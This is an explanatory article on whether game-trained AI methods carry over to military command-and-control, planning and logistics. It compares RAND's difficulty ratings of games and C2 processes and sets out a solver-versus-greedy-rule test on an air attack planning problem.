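# Game-trained AI for military command, planning and logistics

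## What game-trained AI is and which military decisions it is proposed for

A game-trained agent is a computer program that gains its skill mainly by playing a game or simulation many times. During the 2010s, such programs matched or beat expert human players in several games that had seemed to need human abilities, including Go, no-limit poker and the video game StarCraft II. Air forces and armies began to ask whether the same methods could help plan an air campaign, schedule aircraft, manage sensors, move supplies or control uncrewed aircraft. Most of these tasks belong to command and control (C2), which is the authority a commander exercises over assigned forces and the planning and direction that carry it out.

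### One day in an air operations centre

Much of the interest is in the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign. The US Air Force has 21 of these centres and classes them as weapon systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, and their software serves hundreds or thousands of staff. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) divides a centre into five parts: strategy, combat plans, combat operations, intelligence and reconnaissance, and air mobility, which handles transport and refuelling.

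The staff follow the air tasking cycle, the recurring process of planning, issuing, carrying out and assessing air missions. The standard cycle takes 72 hours, though the length varies by theatre. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) attributes this length largely to physical constraints: ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, aircrews need time to plan, and the airfields may be far from the fighting. The cycle remains part of current U.S. Air Force doctrine in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control*, whose latest edition dates from January 2025.

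To plan a Thursday's flying, for example, the Strategy Division writes a directive on Monday that sets out what the flying should achieve. It has already given the commander several courses of action for the whole campaign, which are candidate plans to choose from or modify. The army, the navy and other parts of the joint force nominate targets that fit the directive, and on Tuesday a targeting team in the Combat Plans Division ranks them in a single list.

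Another team then builds the master air attack plan, the daily plan that assigns aircraft, tankers and times to missions. For each target, it looks for the best combination of aircraft, weapon and timing. It has to plan the targets together because a tanker can't refuel two groups of aircraft at the same time. It sends any targets it can't cover back to the targeting team. Once the commander approves the plan, a production team turns it into the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly. Squadrons get their part more than ten hours before flying starts, and crews use that time for detailed planning. If Thursday's flying starts at midnight, squadrons have their part by early Wednesday afternoon. On Thursday, the Combat Operations Division runs the order for 24 hours and adjusts it as things change. Assessing the results then takes days.

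Meanwhile the same headquarters has at least four other orders in hand, at stages from first guidance to final assessment.

Well-known weaknesses in this process explain much of the interest in AI. Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020), in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, point out that a 72-hour cycle is too slow against an enemy who can reach its objectives in 60 hours. Meetings between headquarters take up much of the cycle, and planners rely on chat programs and office software that are not connected to the centre's other applications. Events also change faster than the cycle can accommodate. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 per cent of the aimpoints belonged to targets that staff had planned outside the cycle. Crews can strike such targets within minutes of a report, but planning these strikes is mostly manual, and Lingel and colleagues judge it less efficient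 and riskier than deliberate planning.

In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) reviewed a 2009 draft requirements document for the air operations centre, which lists more than 700 technical requirements. About 44 per cent of these involve reasoning about information to reach a decision, as in drafting a master air attack plan. The rest involve only storing information or passing it on. Walsh and colleagues consider the reasoning tasks the more likely uses for AI, though the count does not show whether any existing program can do them.

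### How a program learns from play

The methods behind the game results are easier to follow in a game small enough to work out by hand. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by taking two, which leaves three. The opponent must then leave one or two counters, and the first player takes whatever remains.

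A program can discover this without being told. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an agent learns to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. Here the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent keeps one number for each move it could make at each size of pile, nine numbers in all, and each number is an estimate of how often that move leads to a win. All nine start at 0.5. After every game the agent updates the numbers for the moves it made:

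new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

A first win raises a move's number from 0.5 to 0.55, and a first loss lowers it to 0.45. The agent mostly plays the move with the highest number, but occasionally tries another at random because the early results may have been luck. The numbers for moves near the end of the game settle first. Taking both counters from a pile of two always wins, so that move's number climbs towards 1. These results then affect the numbers for earlier moves. When both players finish correctly, whoever faces three counters loses, so the number for leaving the opponent three starts to rise.

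What the agent learns depends on its opponents. Against an opponent that moves at random, opening with one counter instead of two still wins three games in four if the agent plays well afterwards. An agent trained only against such opponents might not learn that this opening is weak. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Once the copy has learned to reply by taking one counter, which leaves three, the weak opening loses unless the copy tries a random move. The agent then lowers its estimate of that opening and comes to prefer taking two.

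A table of nine numbers is too small for Go. For large games, a neural network replaces the table and produces estimates even for positions the agent has never encountered. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Combining reinforcement learning with a neural network is called deep reinforcement learning.

Tree search finds the same opening move without training. From five counters the game can run in only eight ways. The program follows each to its end and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best move at every turn. Go offers 361 points for the first stone, and a complete search is impractical, so Monte Carlo tree search samples continuations instead, taking more samples for the moves that have done well so far. It needs a simulator that a program can copy at any point and run forward quickly. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman,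 Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recommends such methods because, given the simulator, they produce sensible play straight away and a team can add learning later. AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, combines search with a network trained by self-play.

### The game results and the military response

Military documents from 2020 and 2021 cite these results most prominently. Walsh and colleagues list all of them except Dota 2, which Goodman and colleagues cover. The dates given are publication dates.

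| Date | Game | What made it hard | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Atari video games | Continuous play, with up to 18 joystick actions | Deep reinforcement learning |
| 2018 | Go, chess and shogi | Vast numbers of positions | Deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2018 | No-limit Texas hold'em poker | Hidden cards | Regret minimisation, which shifts play towards actions that would have done better, plus extra solving during the hand |
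| 2019 | StarCraft II | Hidden information, several players, about 100 million possible actions at each step | Deep reinforcement learning |
| By 2020 | Dota 2 | Teams of five, up to 80,000 possible actions for each player | Deep reinforcement learning |

Language models, which learn mainly from text, have since become another candidate for the same planning work. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a single AlphaZero training run cost roughly $250,000 or more, and that the StarCraft II result cost several million dollars, including the development team's pay.

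Armed forces were already using AI for planning in the 1991 Gulf War, when, Walsh and colleagues report, a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool helped US Transportation Command get tanks and heavy artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks sooner than it otherwise could have. In *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) review other planning projects since the 1990s, including some they had worked on. Those tools gave good results once someone had defined the problem precisely, but when a new weapon or tactic appeared, people had to rewrite the rules, constraints or permitted moves by hand, which was slow and expensive. They hoped that a system that learned the problem from its own experience in a simulator would avoid this work.

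In 2019, the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND, a US research organisation, to examine where AI could serve Air Force command and control (C2). The resulting report, by Walsh and colleagues, starts with AI's successes in games, then rates games and C2 processes against each other. It examines three cases: master air attack planning, sensor management, and personnel recovery, which is the rescue of people cut off in hostile territory. The same year, Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force with lead responsibility for air operations centres, made a separate request to RAND about planning across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace together. That request led to the study by Lingel and colleagues.

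The US Army Research Laboratory started its own project in fiscal year 2020. Narayanan and colleagues, who cite Dota 2 and StarCraft II as the motivation, want an agent that estimates the state of the enemy force, assesses losses on both sides, predicts the enemy's next actions and uses all of this to plan for friendly forces. They ask how much training and data such an agent needs, how it can still perform reasonably when a situation contains details it has not met before, and what happens when humans intervene. They envisage that by 2035 AI-enabled systems will recommend actions to human commanders and issue detailed commands to forces made up mostly of robots.

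British interest was mainly in wargames, which defence staffs use to test plans, compare equipment and prepare for operations. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wanted to make them faster, cheaper or better, and hoped that AI might also discover useful tactics. This is a more modest role than running a battle because a bad move in a wargame harms nobody directly, but a wargame can still lead a government to buy the wrong equipment.

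### What can move from a game to a military use

A system or method transfers if it still performs usefully outside the setting it was developed in. People who talk about "applying game AI" to defence tend to conflate three things that might transfer: the trained agent, the learning method and the game itself.

A trained agent is the finished program, including all the numbers set during training. An agent trained to play StarCraft II has learned which of the game's units to build and where to send them, but this doesn't enable it to assign a tanker. Agents that are transferred to real tasks without further training come from simulators built to resemble those tasks. For example, a program may train in a flight simulator and then control an aircraft.

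A learning method can be reused much more widely than a trained agent. Goodman and colleagues give the example of the algorithm OpenAI used for Dota 2, a team battle game, which had earlier been used in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot movement. The Dota 2 agents used none of what the earlier agents had learned. The program that flew on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in 2020 likewise drew on a board-game algorithm but was trained anew for its task.

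A game can also serve as a test bed for building and trying out new AI. Narayanan and colleagues replaced the map and units in StarCraft II with those of an army battle scenario, then trained a new agent from scratch instead of using the program that had beaten skilled StarCraft players.

These distinctions matter because a victory over human champions is evidence about one trained agent in one game. If a military project reuses only the training method, the victory shows that the method can handle a problem of that size and kind, given enough simulated practice, but someone still has to provide that practice for the new problem. If the project reuses only the game, the victory is little more than the reason people thought of using that game, and the new agent has to be judged by its own results.

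### The argument in five premises

The inference that drew military attention is roughly that, because programs that learned by playing have mastered very complex games, and war is also complex, fast and full of hidden information, such programs can help make real military decisions and make them well. Reaching that conclusion from the games requires five premises.

1. The game shares what makes the decision hard. StarCraft II and an air campaign both involve many moving units and an enemy whose forces are partly hidden. Resemblance at that level is cheap, though. If the difficulty of a master air attack plan lies in scarce tankers and disputed priorities, skill at fighting an unseen enemy bears on only part of the problem.

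2. The simulator behaves like the world, and its score states what the commander wants. In the counter game both hold by definition, because the rules are the game and winning is all that either player wants. A simulated air campaign needs someone to estimate how often missiles hit and how long repairs take, and then to put a number on an aircraft lost against a target destroyed. The agent will pursue that number, whatever it leaves out. Walsh and colleagues note that many defence problems lack simulators that are both fast and faithful.

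3. Skill holds against new opponents and conditions. The opening that beat a random player three times in four lost to a competent one, and that was in a game with nine numbers to learn. A real enemy will do things that no copy of the agent tried in training, and may set out to find whatever it handles badly.

4. The agent works on real equipment. Inside a game the agent receives clean data in a fixed format, and every legal order goes through. An aircraft has sensor noise and delays. In an air operations centre the obstacle is more likely to be software: Walsh and colleagues count more than 50 separate products and applications there, with proprietary interfaces that change often.

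5. People can work with it and correct it. Nobody needs to understand a winning move in Go for it to win. A commander who must approve a plan needs some way to judge it, and the staff need to be able to change one part without wrecking the rest. How much this demands depends on the use. Goodman and colleagues, with wargames in mind, call explainable decisions desirable rather than essential.

The argument depends on all five, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. If the simulator's score is wrong, more training makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong aim. An excellent plan is useless if the centre's software cannot read it or the staff cannot check it before the order has to go out.

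Justifying a research project requires only that the games share some of the difficulty of military decisions and that the method might carry over. Narayanan and colleagues made a claim of about this strength when they called the game results "significant suggestive evidence" that AI might discover tactical concepts from scratch.

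## Comparing the decision with the game

Judging whether a game is hard in the same ways as a military decision requires a definition of "hard". Walsh and colleagues defined it by ten characteristics, drawn from earlier work in computer science, organisational science and operations research. They score each from 0 (not present) to 4 (present to a large extent).

A higher score always means more difficulty, even though some of the names suggest the opposite. A 3 for data availability means data are scarce, and a 3 for reducibility means the problem is hard to split up. The table gives the scores for chess and for managing the sensors of an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) aircraft, which carries a long-range radar.

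| Characteristic | What a high score means | Chess | AWACS sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | People must plan, replan and act quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Rate of environment change | Past tactics and learning soon go out of date | 0 | 3 |
| Problem complexity | There are very many possible situations and actions | 2 | 2 |
| Reducibility | The problem does not split into independent parts | 3 | 2 |
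| Data availability | Good, representative data are scarce | 0 | 2 |
| Environmental clutter or noise | Other signals obscure the ones that matter | 0 | 3 |
| Stochasticity of action outcomes | The same action can have different immediate results | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity of goals | The value of each outcome is unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Incompleteness of information | Much about the situation or the enemy's intentions is unknown | 0 | 2 |
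| Operational risks and benefits | There is a great deal to lose or gain | 0 | 3 |

Each number on the scale has a definition. For tempo, 0 means that responses can take weeks, 1 means days, 2 means hours, 3 means minutes, and 4 means seconds or less.

### Two worked cases

Chess scores 3 for tempo because its faster forms limit players to 5, 15 or 30 minutes. About 10^50 positions are reachable, but many are effectively the same and a player has few moves to choose from, so Walsh and colleagues score complexity at 2. Reducibility scores 3 because the board can't be divided into separate games, although a program can examine different future lines of play in parallel. The other seven characteristics score 0. (The accompanying text gives the number as six, but the table has seven zeros.) The rules never change, a computer can generate any number of games, and both players see the whole board.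 A move always does what it is supposed to do. Checkmate is clearly defined, and nothing of material value depends on it.

An air battle manager aboard an AWACS aircraft controls the radar to detect, track and identify other aircraft. Tempo again scores 3 because the radar has a delay and needs several returns to establish a track. The environment scores 3 because the weather, the enemy's forces and the rules for opening fire may all change frequently. Noise scores 3 because bad weather degrades the radar and the enemy uses stealth and jamming. Risk scores 3 because poor work will probably lead to the loss of aircraft and lives.

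Data availability gets a middling 2 because missions record vast amounts of data and crews can try out the sensors on test ranges, but simulating the enemy's electronic countermeasures is harder. Complexity also gets a 2, because there are many aircraft in the picture and many ways to combine radar modes and directions. The job gets another 2 because it divides partly into subtasks, such as choosing radar modes and interpreting returns. Concealment gets a 2 as well, because much is hidden but other aircraft and sensors can fill in some of the picture. Randomness and goals get the two lowest scores, because sensors only occasionally malfunction and the crew can measure the quality of a track.

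Chess has three of the characteristics, and it scores at least as high as the radar job on each. A chess program has therefore already faced difficulties of that kind and size. But it has faced nothing like jamming, and further success at chess would not show how well it would cope with jamming.

### Ten games and ten C2 processes

Walsh and colleagues scored ten games and AI exercises in this way. Eight are games: tic-tac-toe, Tetris, checkers, chess, Go, Texas hold'em, bridge and StarCraft II. The other two are standard control exercises: CartPole, in which a program keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and HalfCheetah, in which it learns to make a simulated two-legged body run. They compared these with ten C2 processes from the US Air Force, Army and Navy, including master air attack planning, personnel recovery, Tomahawk cruise missile planning and nuclear retargeting.

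Thirty per cent of the scores for the games were above 0, compared with 93 per cent of those for the C2 processes. The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics and the median C2 process had 9.

The averages of the published ratings show where the games differ from the military decision. The middle column covers only hold'em, bridge and StarCraft II, the three games with hidden information.

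| Characteristic | All ten games | Three hidden-information games | Ten C2 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Rate of environment change | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Problem complexity | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Reducibility | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Data availability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Environmental clutter or noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Stochasticity of action outcomes | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
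| Clarity of goals | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Incompleteness of information | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Operational risks and benefits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Games and military decisions differ most in data and risk, followed by environmental change and noise. Anyone with a game's rules can produce more data by playing it again. Personnel recovery has no simulator and only dozens of past cases to learn from, and the Army does not routinely record what its formal planning process produces. Changing conditions make the shortage worse, since old data may describe an enemy who has moved or rules that no longer apply. Walsh and colleagues attribute much of AI's superhuman play to algorithms that exploit regularity, which both nature and the enemy disrupt in military tasks.

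The decision and the game hardly differ in complexity, even though a battlefield is much more complicated than a board, because planners at headquarters leave most of the detail to other people or machines. For example, a Tomahawk missile can move in many ways through continuous space, but its planner only sets waypoints.

The number of possible situations is also a poor guide to difficulty, as Goodman and colleagues show with Atari games. An Atari agent could in principle receive about 10^70,000 different images. DeepMind's researchers reduced that number to about 10^6,000 before training, with no noticeable loss of performance, because small differences on the screen seldom matter. Small differences usually don't matter in wargames either, but an agent has to learn the exceptions. For example, an infantry company can change the battle by moving a few metres out of a dense wood and into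 the enemy's view.

The games score clearly higher only on tempo, partly because of the level of command being compared. Goodman and colleagues contrast two commercial wargames. In *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations* a player can give orders every second, while in *Flashpoint Campaigns* the player enters orders at a few set points and then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated fighting. Most of RAND's ten processes are closer to *Flashpoint Campaigns*. A pilot manoeuvring in combat would score 4 on tempo.

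### How much weight the ratings can bear

Only one officer, serving or retired and with at least two years' experience of the job, rated each C2 process, so Walsh and colleagues could not check whether a second officer would have agreed. Two members of the project team rated each game. Their scores never differed by more than one point, and they settled the differences by discussion. Different people therefore scored the processes and the games, and a shared scale with written examples only partly makes up for that.

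Some individual scores look odd. CartPole, a pole-balancing task, gets 3 for complexity, while StarCraft II gets 2. StarCraft II also gets 0 for randomness, although Goodman and colleagues class it as a game with random outcomes, saying that combat damage varies. Correcting a few such scores would barely change the averages, but a one-point difference is not a good reason to choose one project over another.

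The headline percentages also depend on counting any score above 0 as "present", even a 1, which means less than moderate in the discussion of AWACS sensors. If only scores of 2 or more count, the figure falls from 93 to 70 per cent for C2 and from 30 to 28 per cent for games.

The choice of games matters more. Tic-tac-toe, with one characteristic out of ten, counts as much as StarCraft II, with five, although no one cites tic-tac-toe as evidence that AI could run an air campaign. Bridge has six characteristics, the most of any game on the list. For hold'em, bridge and StarCraft II alone, 53 per cent of scores are above 0, and 47 per cent are 2 or more. The same ratings can therefore give a gap between games and C2 as wide as 63 percentage points or as narrow as 23.

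Even after these changes, the three hidden-information games still match or exceed the C2 processes on tempo, complexity, randomness and missing information, and remain far below them on environment change, data, noise and risk. Anyone using the list should therefore look at the separate scores and ignore the total, which also treats ten unlike things as equal. Risk, for example, may not make a problem harder to learn, but it makes mistakes more serious, so an agent needs more testing. Walsh and colleagues also suspect that the difficulties amplify one another, which a simple sum does not capture.

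They also conclude that the C2 processes "exemplify wicked problems". The term comes from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 listed ten properties that separate "wicked" planning problems from "tame" ones. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and is essentially unique, its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and the planner has no right to be wrong. The scores for risk fit this description well. The scores for unclear goals fit it less well, averaging only 1.1 across the ten processes, with three processes at 0. Master air attack planning gets a 1 because its planners start from a ranked list of targets. That score may be too low, since a ranking does not show how many aircraft each target is worth. "Wicked" better suits Army intelligence preparation of the battlefield, in which staff gather and interpret intelligence for planners, and which scores 3 for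 unclear goals.

### Later games

The list stops at StarCraft II, but AI has since moved on to games that look more like war, such as Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy's pieces stand, but not what they are until two pieces meet. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that won 42 of 50 ranked online matches and placed third on the platform. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat the game's most decorated player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. He had three weeks and 20 games to find its weaknesses, and it could not adapt to him.

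Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Its pieces have more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. Perolat and colleagues also point out that its positions do not break into manageable sub-problems as easily as poker's do. Stratego still differs from military decisions in the other ways that games do: the rules are fixed, the pieces' positions are always known, capturing the flag is a clear goal, and a computer can play game after game.

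Besides learning to play, Ataraxos trains a separate network to predict the hidden pieces. Before each move, it draws likely arrangements from that network and plays out its options against them. The network can learn to do this because the true identity of every hidden piece is available in self-play. Intelligence staff can seldom check their guesses so completely. Sokota and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

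Diplomacy also requires players to reason about other people's intentions. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a game with no element of chance, in which no player can win without help from others. One country's move may succeed only if another's unit supports it, so players cannot plan for their own units alone. In the full game, which Meta's agent Cicero plays, the players also negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes how they use private messages to form alliances, make promises and deceive one another. RAND's list covers part of this, since its definition of missing information includes an adversary's goals and intent. It omits allies who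 are also rivals, though any commander of a coalition has to deal with them. But a player still wins Diplomacy by controlling a set number of places on a fixed map.

The newest results follow the same pattern. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator produces more than 40 million frames a second on one processor.

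The reply is therefore half right. Games have become more like war in how much information they hide, although hold'em and bridge already scored well on that measure. Data is still more plentiful in games than in war, and the recent successes relied on that.

Goodman and colleagues identified another gap in 2020 when they compared games with computer wargames on 14 features they chose. StarCraft II and Dota 2 were the most similar overall. Some simpler Atari games were closer in their scoring, because wargames often award points for several aims, while StarCraft II has only a winner and a loser. None of the games, nor even the two commercial wargames, restricted what units report to their commander. In StarCraft II, the player can see whatever any unit sees. A real commander has to wait for a message, and a unit under fire may send only a rough estimate of who is shooting at it.

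### Building closer test beds

Walsh and colleagues recommended new test beds that resemble C2 tasks "in kind and in intensity". Recent projects provide parts of such test beds. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) describes a test for language models based on hundreds of thousands of replays from Miao-Suan, a wargame platform. Its questions cover terrain, the identity and position of units, and the balance of forces. The replays record real play of simulated battles, so they represent real battles only as well as the wargame does.

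Other projects focus on simulating how a plan would play out. *IFPV* (2026) criticises many existing systems for neglecting physical movement and weapon engagements, and links a plan generator to a simulation that includes them. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) proposes loading current terrain, mission and enemy positions into a military simulator with realistic combat physics, so that a tactical leader can compare courses of action. It describes a prototype design, so it does not yet show that the approach works. *WARBENCH* (2026) concerns the goals that models are scored on. It objects to using only enemy casualties or ground taken, and calls for also testing whether models' decisions stay within legal and ethical limits.

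There is less research on processes with high RAND scores. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) finds limited research on fitting AI into the Army's Military Decision Making Process or its intelligence preparation of the battlefield. Both are among RAND's ten processes and score 3 for environment change, reducibility, scarce data, noise and risk.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what a test bed should represent. People who test driverless cars can list the weather, road types and speeds a car will encounter. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that such a list is hard to make for C2 because an enemy is contesting the conditions. It suggests that testers declare a specific role and its assumptions, sample scenarios within those limits, and claim no coverage beyond them. RAND's characteristics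 could serve as headings for that declaration. A team would have to state, for instance, how much jamming its scenarios include and how often the rules of engagement change.

### What a mismatch shows about transfer

When a game lacks some feature of the real decision, such as noise, winning the game is no evidence of good decisions where that feature is present. The learning method may still work there. The U-2 program, for instance, drew on an algorithm from board games, which score 0 for most of the list.

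Some gaps between the game and the real decision are also easier to close than others. A developer can add false radar returns to a simulator in an afternoon. It is much harder to model how an enemy will change tactics, because the relevant data may not exist. A simulation cannot put real lives at stake, so developers have to address that gap through stricter testing.

A close match between the game and the decision would not be conclusive either. Bridge shares six characteristics with command and control (C2), but the scores describe only kinds of difficulty, and two problems can be difficult in the same ways and have nothing else in common.

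Walsh and colleagues say that their results do not detract from what AI has achieved in games. They suggest that the Air Force start with C2 processes that have fewer of the ten characteristics, or give AI only the suitable subtasks within a larger process. If a score of 2 or more counts as having a characteristic, nuclear retargeting has nine and master air attack planning has seven. Tomahawk planning has four, the fewest of the ten processes. One of the four is scarce data, which scores 3, so a team that started with Tomahawk planning would still need to find or build something for its agent to practise on.

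## Choosing a method for planning, scheduling and logistics

Before building a training environment, a team should check whether the task needs a learning agent. Many planning tasks are optimisation problems, in which the planner looks for the choices that maximise or minimise some quantity within given limits. Software such as the replanning tool from the 1991 Gulf War was helping with these problems long before the game results.

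A game-trained agent therefore has to do better than two established rivals, exact solvers and simple rules.

### How solvers and simple rules work

Suppose a commander has four aircraft and three possible missions. Mission A is worth 10 points and needs all four aircraft. Missions B and C are worth 7 and 6 points and need two aircraft each. Let a, b and c equal 1 if the mission flies and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then:

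maximise 10a + 7b + 6c, while keeping 4a + 2b + 2c ≤ 4

A greedy rule takes missions in order of value until the aircraft run out. Here it picks A and scores 10. The best plan flies B and C and scores 13, so the greedy plan falls 23 per cent short. But the rule is very fast, and its steps are easy to follow.

An exact solver searches for the best plan and proves that no better one exists. Using a method called branch and bound, it divides the possible plans into groups, or branches, and calculates an upper limit on the score of any plan in each branch. Once it has found the plan worth 13, it can discard every plan that includes A, because A uses all the aircraft and no such plan can score more than 10. Real planning problems are usually mixed-integer programs, which combine quantities that must be whole numbers, such as aircraft, with others that need not be, such as fuel.

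A solver can run for hours on a large problem. Someone who stops it early still has the best plan found so far and a limit on the score any plan could achieve. The difference between that plan's score and the limit is the optimality gap, which also limits how much a learning agent could improve on the plan. If the plan is within 2 per cent of the best possible score, no agent can improve on it by more than about 2 per cent.

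### What a planning method has to be good at

Plan quality is only one consideration. Walsh and colleagues compare methods by eight capabilities and score each from 0 to 4. To find out which capabilities matter most, they had 49 AI researchers, most of whom worked in military settings, rate how important each one is for each of the ten characteristics that make C2 problems hard. The participants then read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings, though only 25 took part in that final round.

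The panel judged 36 of the pairs extremely important. It rated robustness extremely important for nine of the ten characteristics, but optimality for only one, high operational risk.

| Capability | What a high score means | Panel rank | Share of DARPA performance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Gives reasonable outputs, or fails safely, in conditions nobody anticipated | 1 | 10% |
| Assuredness | An expert can establish that the system works as intended | 2 | Not counted |
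| Learning | Improves with training or experience | 3 | 8% |
| Explainability | An expert can understand why the system gave a particular output | 4 | Not counted |
| Data efficiency | Needs little training data | 5 | 6% |
| Computational efficiency | Time and memory grow slowly as the problem gets bigger | 6 | 14% |
| Soundness | Returns only valid answers, such as plans that crews can actually fly | 7 | 44% |
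| Optimality | Returns the answer with the best possible score | 8 | 18% |

The last column comes from a separate count. Walsh and colleagues collected 241 metrics from 30 announcements in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of the US military's early-stage research, invited proposals between 2014 and 2020. Soundness made up 44 per cent of the performance measures and robustness 10 per cent. Only a third of the programmes had any measure of robustness. (Assuredness and explainability have no figure because Walsh and colleagues counted them as measures of suitability.)

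Walsh and colleagues offer two reasons for the mismatch. Academic AI researchers traditionally compare systems by accuracy, and most accuracy metrics fall under soundness or optimality. Developers also tend to show that a system works in a few cases before testing it in many. This second practice does little harm, provided that someone does the wider testing later.

Optimality ranked last. In their written comments, panel members mostly argued that a perfect plan is unattainable in a complex problem, that there is no time to find one, or that "optimal" means nothing when the goals are unclear. These arguments don't imply that a commander should be indifferent between a good plan and a mediocre one.

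The ranking is unfavorable to game-trained agents. Walsh and colleagues rated ten AI methods, four of which learn. The learning methods average 0.8 for robustness, compared with 2.0 for the others, 0 for assuredness, compared with 3.3, and 0.8 for data efficiency, compared with 3.7. Their main advantage is computational efficiency, at 3.3 against 1.8, because most of the computation happens during training. The two groups score about the same on optimality. These averages rest on few methods, and the team interviewed only one knowledgeable RAND researcher about each, but the differences in assuredness and data efficiency are too large for one or two doubtful ratings to explain.

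A program can play games well without learning. Iterated-width planning needs an accurate simulator but no training, and it explores a line of play only if that line leads to something the search has not yet encountered. Walsh and colleagues compare it with the deep Q-learning behind the Atari results and say both methods play as well as the most skilled humans.

### A master air attack plan, solved two ways

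Walsh and colleagues tried a solver and a greedy rule on the master air attack plan. Two shifts of planners normally spend 24 hours on it, largely by hand. The test case, from Kevin Rossillon's 2015 work on scheduling in air operations centres, has 20 aircraft of five types, four tankers, eight bases and 50 candidate missions.

Each mission arrives partly planned, with start and end points, a duration and a package, which is the set of one to seven aircraft it needs. The program decides which missions fly, when they fly, which individual aircraft go, and which tanker refuels them at which orbit. Its objective is:

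maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₅₀x₅₀

Here v is a mission's value, and x is 1 if the mission flies and 0 if it doesn't. The values fall into three tiers, spaced so that one mission in the top tier is worth many in the bottom tier. Every plan has to satisfy these constraints:

- Each mission that flies gets its full package.
- It starts and finishes within the 24 hours.
- The tankers carry enough fuel for the missions assigned to them, and every aircraft can get home.
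- An aircraft flies again only after returning to base for maintenance, fuel and weapons.

The model also assumes that every aircraft and tanker stays available all day, that any tanker can refuel any aircraft, and that refuelling takes no time. It leaves out chance events, so the enemy never shoots anything down.

Walsh and colleagues began with 100 small problems, each with ten missions drawn from the 50. The solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, found the best plan every time, apparently within 15 seconds. The greedy rule found it in 46 of the 100. The full problem was much harder for the solver.

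| Result on the full problem | Greedy rule | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best possible score | Within 17% after 2 seconds | Within 2% after 10 hours |
| Missions flown | 31 | 32 |
| Missions refuelled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |

The solver overtook the rule after ten minutes and took the remaining nine-plus hours to close most of the gap. These times are from a modest computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a headquarters could probably shorten them.

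The largest practical difference is in tanker use. The solver aligned the start times of missions in the same area so that one tanker could refuel several of them. A rule that schedules missions one at a time cannot do this. The saving could free tankers for other missions or reduce the cost of the plan.

Walsh and colleagues say the solver scored higher because it skipped some high-priority missions to fly a larger number of less important ones. Their counts by priority tier contradict this, because they show the solver flying more top-tier missions than the rule did. The solver's counts also add up to 31 missions instead of 32. The explanation may be right and the counts wrong, but there isn't enough information in the published figures to tell.

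The solver was also easy to adapt to new priorities. When communications are poor, it helps to draw each package from as few bases as possible, so Walsh and colleagues added a penalty for mixing bases. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, with no loss in the total value of the missions flown. A learning agent would normally need more training after such a change. Walsh and colleagues also propose capping a plan's total risk and solving again at different caps, which would show a commander how much mission value could be gained by accepting more risk. This is useful when nobody wants to decide in advance how much risk to aircraft a target is worth.

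A game-trained agent could improve on the ten-hour plan by about 2 per cent at most, and planners have 24 hours, so they have time to produce that plan. The agent could help more in the first ten minutes, when the rule's plan is the best available and still falls up to 17 per cent short. Those minutes matter if new information arrives during the day and the staff must replan. Lingel and colleagues expect a shift from deliberate planning towards this kind of dynamic planning. A real target list may also be far longer than 50, which would slow the solver considerably.

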